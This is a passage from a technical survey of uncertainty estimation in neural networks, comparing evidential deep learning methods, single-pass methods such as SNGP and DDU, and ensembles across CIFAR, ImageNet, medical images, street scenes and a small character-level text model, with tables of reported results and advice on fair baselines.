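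At τ = 1, the best output has a total evidence of exactly 1. For an unambiguous CIFAR-10 image, the concentration is 1.14 for the correct class and 0.14 for each of the others, which gives a top probability of 0.48 and a vacuity of 0.58. These values do not depend on the number of training images.

The trained networks are evidently far from this optimum. Liu and colleagues report 90.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 4.6 percentage points, which together imply an average top probability of at least 85%. GEDL's results therefore depend on something other than the minimum of its stated loss, such as how training approaches that minimum.

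Liu and colleagues accept that evidential uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. They interpret vacuity as distributional uncertainty, and support this by showing that it closely follows the mutual information and variance of the Dirichlet. All three are computed from the same output and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S, so they would agree even if S were meaningless. An ensemble's disagreement, which is not computed from the Dirichlet, followed a different trend on corrupted images.

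With VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, GEDL used vacuity to detect SVHN with an AUPR of 0.926, compared with 0.850 for R-EDL, though GEDL's results had a standard deviation of 0.060 across runs. GEDL was slightly worse than R-EDL at detecting CIFAR-100, at 0.854 compared with 0.877. In an ablation that used the top class probability to detect SVHN, the changing prior strength gave the largest gain, from 0.892 to 0.936.

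### A variational derivation and a cap on evidence

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, start from the complaint that the original penalty leaves evidence for the correct class free to grow without limit. Their method, VI-EDL, keeps the squared error but penalises all the evidence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\|y-\pi\|^2\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

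Shen and colleagues analysed this loss under the name of the original evidential method, so its optimum is again a fixed target. Tang and colleagues set β to 0.5 for CIFAR-10. At that value, minimising the loss numerically for an unmistakable image gives a concentration of about 1.35 for the correct class and 1 for every other class. The vacuity is then 0.97 and the top probability only 0.13, however large the training set is.

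The number of training examples n appears in their theory only in a bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data. The gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but this does not show whether the Dirichlet narrows. They also use the bound to argue that adding 1 to each class's evidence is optimal. The bound is best for the smallest prior allowed, but they allow only values of at least 1, which excludes the smaller values that worked best in R-EDL and GEDL.

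VI-EDL also replaces the last layer. Each class has a learned prototype vector $r_c$, and the evidence depends on the angle between the prototype and the feature vector h:

$$e_c=\mathrm{softplus}\big(\gamma(\cos(h,r_c)-m)\big)$$

The scale γ and the margin m are learned. The cosine cannot exceed 1, so evidence is bounded, and an unusually long feature vector cannot increase it. An unfamiliar input will still receive high evidence if its features point in the same direction as a prototype.

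The table gives the AUROC with an 18-layer residual network. BloodMNIST, PathMNIST and OrganMNIST contain medical images of blood cells, tissue and organs.

| Trained on | Tested against | Ensemble of five | Original evidential loss | VI-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.873 | 0.804 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.843 | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| BloodMNIST | PathMNIST | 0.440 | 0.313 | 0.720 |
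| BloodMNIST | OrganMNIST | 0.513 | 0.153 | 0.775 |

The gains on medical images are large, but the CIFAR-10 baselines are weak. The ordinary classifier reached 82.9% accuracy and VI-EDL reached 92.3%, while Ray obtained over 93% from an 18-layer residual network with ordinary training. Removing both the penalty and the new layer reduced VI-EDL's accuracy to 66.9% and its AUROC on SVHN to 0.333. The AUROC was 0.815 with only the new layer and 0.825 with only the penalty. Both changes help in this setup, but neither makes the uncertainty depend on the amount of data.

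### Counting evidence in text

Researchers can use text to check evidence against real counts. A language model predicts the next token (a piece of text) from the text before it, and software can count exactly how often that preceding text occurred in the training data. *Decoupling Is Not Identification* (Wang, 2026) did this with a small model that predicts the next character of *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight.

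The usual evidential output, with α = e + 1, rules out confident predictions from little evidence. With 48 possible characters, a probability of 0.99 requires a total concentration of at least 4,700. Yet high confidence in the next letter can be reasonable even for a string that is not in the training data, if it almost spells a word that is. Wang therefore gives the prediction and the total concentration separate outputs, so that either can change without the other.

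This separation makes the combination possible, but the model still has to learn when to use it. Wang therefore adds a loss that pulls the logarithm of the total concentration towards the logarithm of the string's count plus a constant. The model receives no count labels for 20% of the strings, and the table shows how well it ranks these strings. The correlation controls for the model's ordinary confidence. Each pair contains a string that occurred at most twice and one that occurred at least 20 times, and the model predicts the same character for both with similar confidence. The last column is the AUROC for recognising test strings absent from the training text.

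| Training | Accuracy | Correlation with count | Pairs ranked correctly | New strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential loss | 44.5% | 0.001 | 53% | 0.508 |
| Evidential loss with counts | 44.1% | 0.022 | 58% | 0.562 |
| Cross-entropy with counts | 48.3% | 0.201 | 82% | 0.772 |

With the evidential loss alone, the model learned essentially nothing about counts. A stronger count term helped, but accuracy fell to 33.6% in a single run at the highest weight. Cross-entropy with counts worked much better, and its accuracy was only a little below the 48.7% of an ordinary model.

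Even the best model estimated the size of the counts poorly. Across all strings without count labels, it had almost twice the error of a constant guess, though it did better on frequent strings. Its vacuity was also useless for deciding which predictions to withhold. Wang measured the average error rate as the model answered progressively less certain cases. Ranking by entropy gave 0.283, while ranking by vacuity gave 0.515, almost the same as the model's overall error rate of 0.517. More than half the errors were on strings in the training data, often because several continuations were possible.

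These results come from one novel and a tiny model, so they are weak evidence about large language models. Exact counts would also be less informative for large models, because nearly every context of thousands of tokens would be unique. Even with eight characters of context, the million-character training text contains more than 500,000 different strings. Wang suggests other targets, such as how densely the training data cover similar meanings. Whatever the target, the experiment indicates that switching a language model to an evidential loss will not by itself make its uncertainty reflect how much relevant training data it had.

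### Using the method as a heuristic

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* gives an unusually explicit defence of evidential learning as a heuristic. The paper models the probability of a click on a search result as the chance that the user looks at its position multiplied by the chance that the result is attractive. A click rate of 20% could mean 0.4 × 0.5 or 0.25 × 0.8, so the data often leave considerable doubt about each factor. Most existing models return only a single estimate of each factor.

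The new model outputs a beta distribution (a Dirichlet over two outcomes) for each factor. Training maximises the likelihood of the clicks, averaged over these distributions. Like the unpenalised losses that Bengs and colleagues analysed, this objective is best when all the weight is on a single set of factor values. More clicks on the same result do not remove this problem, because the result has one true attractiveness that all its clicks share.

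The paper still uses evidential learning for practical reasons. The method is easy to apply, and Meinert and colleagues argue that it can provide a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. A neural network can also predict distributions for new search results from their features, which an earlier Bayesian click model could not do because it stored separate parameters for each document.

This defence is sensible where the alternative is no uncertainty estimate. But the width of the distributions depends partly on the entropy penalty and early stopping, which are unrelated to the number of clicks the model was trained on. A search engine could use the distributions to choose which results to explore if tests show that the ranking helps, but it should not treat them as probabilities that a result is attractive.

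## Measured comparisons with ensembles and plain classifiers

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced one of the methods they compare, and outside tests can give very different results. DDU trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.979 in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, but only 0.663 when Postels and colleagues ran it alongside other single-pass methods. Studies that train several families of methods under the same conditions are a better guide to whether one network can match an ensemble.

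### Right and wrong predictions on corrupted images

Postels and colleagues ran the first broad test of this kind in 2022. They trained 50-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on the clean test images and on copies corrupted in 15 ways, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. They measured how well the uncertainty score separated each network's wrong predictions from its right ones.

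The table gives averages over five runs, with accuracy measured on clean images. MIR and DCU fit Gaussians to the features, as DDU does, but MIR uses reconstruction training and DCU uses contrastive training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, errors (AUROC) | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, errors (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, softmax entropy | 88.2% | 0.782 | 61.0% | 0.762 |
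| Dropout sampling | 88.5% | 0.866 | 61.5% | 0.818 |
| Ensemble | 91.0% | 0.850 | 62.8% | 0.824 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 61.1% | 0.788 |
| DCU | 94.5% | 0.794 | 64.2% | 0.750 |
| MIR | 88.9% | 0.790 | 61.7% | 0.726 |
| Posterior Network | 88.2% | 0.784 | 52.0% | 0.743 |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | – | – |
| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 60.9% | 0.635 |

No single-pass method matched the ensemble or dropout. SNGP came closest. It closed three quarters of the gap between the plain network and the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and about two fifths on CIFAR-100. It was the only single-pass method that beat the plain network on both datasets, and the only one that took its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities. DDU did far worse than softmax entropy, and DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100.

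The tuning may have hurt some methods. Postels and colleagues chose the settings that minimised the validation loss, which rewards good classification rather than good uncertainty estimates. This set the weight of DUQ's gradient penalty to zero, which removed DUQ's protection against feature collapse. It also set the limit on stretching for SNGP and DDU to 7, looser than the 3 to 6 used in earlier work. The networks were also less accurate than those in other papers, where plain classifiers reach about 96% on CIFAR-10.

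### Street scenes

Postels and colleagues also tested semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. One test used corrupted versions of Cityscapes, a set of photographs of city streets. For the other, they trained networks on midday scenes from a driving simulator and tested them on scenes that became gradually rainier, or gradually darker until the sun was below the horizon.

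Besides the AUROC, the table gives the relative area under the lift curve, which measures how much accuracy improves when only the more certain predictions are kept. A random ordering of the predictions scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

| Method | Cityscapes, AUROC | Simulated driving, AUROC | Simulated driving, lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.815 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
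| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

On simulated driving, DDU ranked predictions slightly worse than chance. SNGP scored slightly lower than softmax entropy on both measures, although Postels and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms softmax entropy here too. The differences are tiny, and dropout also scored below the plain network, so this test gives little reason to use anything more elaborate than the plain network. However, in the darkest scenes, every model that Postels and colleagues illustrate labelled most of the sky as a building, and the plain network was the most confident in that error.

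### Why a good OOD detector can miss mistakes

When trained on CIFAR-10, DCU was better than the ensemble at detecting out-of-distribution inputs but clearly worse at detecting wrong predictions. Its AUROC was 0.992 for detecting SVHN and 0.921 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.937 and 0.758 for the ensemble.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 clean images wrong and 400 of 1,000 corrupted ones. A score of 1 for every corrupted image and 0 for every clean one detects OOD images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for detecting errors is only 0.70, because mistakes and correct predictions within each group get the same score.

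Feature densities have a similar limitation, because they measure how common an input's features are, not whether the prediction is right. Postels and colleagues also point out that these methods measure how inputs vary under one fixed set of weights and ignore other weights that would also fit the training data.

This explanation does not account for DDU's results, because in this study DDU was poor at OOD detection as well. Its AUROC was 0.638 against CIFAR-100, also far below the original figure of 0.913. The loose limit on stretching may be partly responsible.

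### What the constraints contribute

If feature constraints improve uncertainty estimates, strengthening them should help, at least up to a point. To check this, Postels and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST with constraints of different strengths and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They correlated constraint strength with the lift measure.

For DUQ and MIR, the setting is the weight of a loss term, so a larger value means a stronger constraint. The correlation was −0.83 for DUQ, whose scores got worse as the gradient penalty increased, and 0.76 for MIR. For SNGP and DDU, the setting is the limit on stretching, so a smaller value means a stronger constraint. Their correlations were 0.58 and −0.30 respectively, but it is unclear whether these refer to the limit itself or to the strength of the constraint. Either way, the signs are opposite, although both methods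 use spectral normalisation. The networks were also three-layer stacks without the residual connections that spectral normalisation needs to prevent collapse.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, reached a similar conclusion with Natural Posterior Network and DUE. Combining residual connections with spectral normalisation reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Reconstruction training did not prevent collapse. The combination improved OOD detection on simple tasks but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or medical tissue images. It also made the classifier less accurate on shifted data. For example, a digit classifier that must preserve colour does worse when the digits' colours change.

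Feature quality mattered more. The table shows the AUROC for OOD detection, averaged over five OOD sets, for 50-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-100. Detection uses the epistemic score for Natural Posterior Network and predictive entropy for DUE.

| Pretraining | Natural Posterior Network | DUE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.858 | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.769 | 0.817 |
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.902 |

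Pretraining on ImageNet helped both methods, but it exposes the network to a much wider range of photographs, so some of the OOD images may be less unfamiliar. Training the feature extractor and the uncertainty layer together worked better than adding that layer to a frozen network. By contrast, changing DUE's kernel altered its AUROC on CIFAR-100 by less than 0.01.

Charpentier and colleagues replaced the simple radial flow in Natural Posterior Network with a more flexible one, which raised the method's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.510 to 0.729. A poor result for this method in another benchmark may therefore be due to the choice of flow.

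### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

All these tests use natural or randomly corrupted images, but an attacker can search for inputs that produce a misleading uncertainty score. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) presents attacks that make networks with Dirichlet outputs assign low uncertainty to OOD inputs and high uncertainty to familiar ones. With standard training, the uncertainty scores did not robustly identify correct predictions or adversarial inputs. The paper also explores adversarial training as a remedy, using random noise and attacks on either the label or the uncertainty score.

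### Whether the two scores are separate

Reporting aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately is useful only if the two scores contain different information. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet, which is much larger than the datasets in most earlier comparisons. They started from a pretrained 50-layer residual network and trained 18 methods for 50 epochs each, with five random seeds. They tested a nineteenth method, DUQ, only on CIFAR-10, because it had memory and stability problems on ImageNet.

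Twelve methods produced a second-order distribution, which was used to compute the average entropy as the aleatoric score and the mutual information as the epistemic score. The rank correlation between the two scores was at least 0.78 for every method, including ensembles. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much by using disagreement among human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty. Its correlation with the models' epistemic scores was at most 0.45, so they attribute any correlation above that to the methods. The unavoidable correlation could be somewhat higher, because many images have tied values for human disagreement, which lowers a rank correlation.

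A high correlation is unsurprising for evidential losses because, at the fixed target that Shen and colleagues derived, the epistemic score contains no information beyond the class probabilities.

The two scores were much less correlated when they came from different parts of the network, with a rank correlation of only 0.15 between softmax entropy and the Mahalanobis score. DDU works on the same principle, but it was the worst of the 18 methods at OOD detection, with an AUROC of 0.675. The OOD images were mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs that still showed familiar objects, so the test was quite different from detecting street numbers. The Mahalanobis score came first, but it had been trained on the same corruptions at the same severity, and it no longer led at the next severity level.

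The best second-order method for OOD detection was the shallow ensemble, in which several output layers share one feature extractor, so it needs only a single forward pass. However, Mucsányi and colleagues chose the best of up to 14 ways to turn each second-order distribution into a score. With mutual information as the score, the shallow ensemble did no better than a plain network.

Most methods were within 0.014 of the plain network's AUROC at detecting wrong predictions. The original evidential method and Posterior Network were considerably better, but they also classified less accurately. A weaker classifier can have a higher AUROC because its additional mistakes are easy to spot. When Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy, the advantage disappeared.

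They also found that results on small images are a poor guide to results on large ones. For nine of 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. As the corruption increased, error detection worsened along with accuracy on CIFAR-10 but stayed nearly constant on ImageNet, even when accuracy fell below 25%. The ranking that Postels and colleagues found on CIFAR may therefore not hold for larger datasets.

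### The 2026 benchmark

Hofman and colleagues provide the most recent broad comparison, also with 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet. In their first task, selective prediction, the model declines to answer the cases it is most uncertain about, and the evaluator measures its accuracy on the rest. Over three runs, the plain network was highly competitive, while the original evidential method and Posterior Network consistently did worse.

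The second task was to detect close-ups of textures and photographs of plants, which look very different from ImageNet images. The ensemble clearly beat the plain network, and the two evidential methods were again among the worst.

These results count against evidential learning at scale, but the training recipe may explain part of them. Hofman and colleagues used the squared-error loss with exponential evidence, a combination that had done poorly in Pandey and Yu's CIFAR-100 experiment. A comparison using a logarithmic loss would be a stronger test.

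The third task was active learning. On two tabular datasets, most methods failed to beat a plain network when the examples it had labeled for training were chosen at random. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did best, but mainly because they classify better. Even with randomly chosen examples, they matched a plain network whose examples were chosen by uncertainty. DUQ came close to the ensembles with a single network, much better than its results elsewhere would suggest.

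Total uncertainty worked at least as well as epistemic uncertainty for choosing examples to label. This counts against the usual argument that active learning needs an epistemic score, though the reason may only be that current epistemic scores are poor. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where additional labels are useful.

### Training and prediction costs

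Single-pass methods reduce computation mostly at prediction time. Postels and colleagues measured the time per image on CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer residual network and one GPU. The last row gives a calculated time for five plain networks run one after another.

| Method | Training (ms) | Prediction (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| MIR | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
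| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| Dropout, ten samples | 1.13 | 5.17 |
| Ensemble of five | 5.70 | 1.80 |

SNGP is about four times as fast as the ensemble at prediction and a little over twice as fast in training. Much of its training overhead may come from the implementation, because Postels and colleagues calculate that spectral normalisation should add only about as much work to each training step as one more image, and they used 128 images per step. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that SNGP and DUE took about as long to train as an ordinary network.

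Probabilistic skip connections can be used with an already trained classifier without retraining it. Jimenez and Katzfuss report that these connections match or exceed single-pass methods that require a modified training procedure.

Although single-network methods offer these savings, *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that they depend on one model's prediction, which can make them very sensitive to the architecture, training procedure and training data. The conflicting results for DDU and DUQ support this.

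### Baselines for a fair test

The plain classifier is the most important baseline, and it should be trained as carefully as the method under test. Ray reports an average AUROC for OOD detection of 0.867 for a plain network, 0.858 for an evidential one and 0.883 for an ensemble of five. But the plain network's accuracy was only 87.1%, while the ensemble, which used the same architecture, reached 95.3%. In Postels and colleagues' experiment, the ensemble gained less than three percentage points over a single network. Ray's plain network was therefore probably undertrained, and a properly trained one might have detected more OOD images.

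A method that trains on OOD images should be compared with a baseline that trains on the same images, such as a softmax classifier trained to give every class equal probability on them. Ray's detector did about as well when trained without SVHN images (0.938 against 0.937), so those images may have made little difference. But that version still trained on random noise, which was also in the tests.

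Ensembles of five or ten networks are the usual benchmark, but a smaller ensemble that uses as much compute as the single-pass method would be a fairer comparison. In Postels and colleagues' timings, two plain networks take about as long to train as one SNGP network. A shallow ensemble also belongs in the comparison because it needs little more compute than a plain network.

In active learning, the evaluator should also run each model with examples chosen at random for labeling, since an ensemble can score higher only because it is a better classifier. For the other tasks, the evaluator should report accuracy next to every AUROC for error detection, and choose the uncertainty score before seeing the test results.
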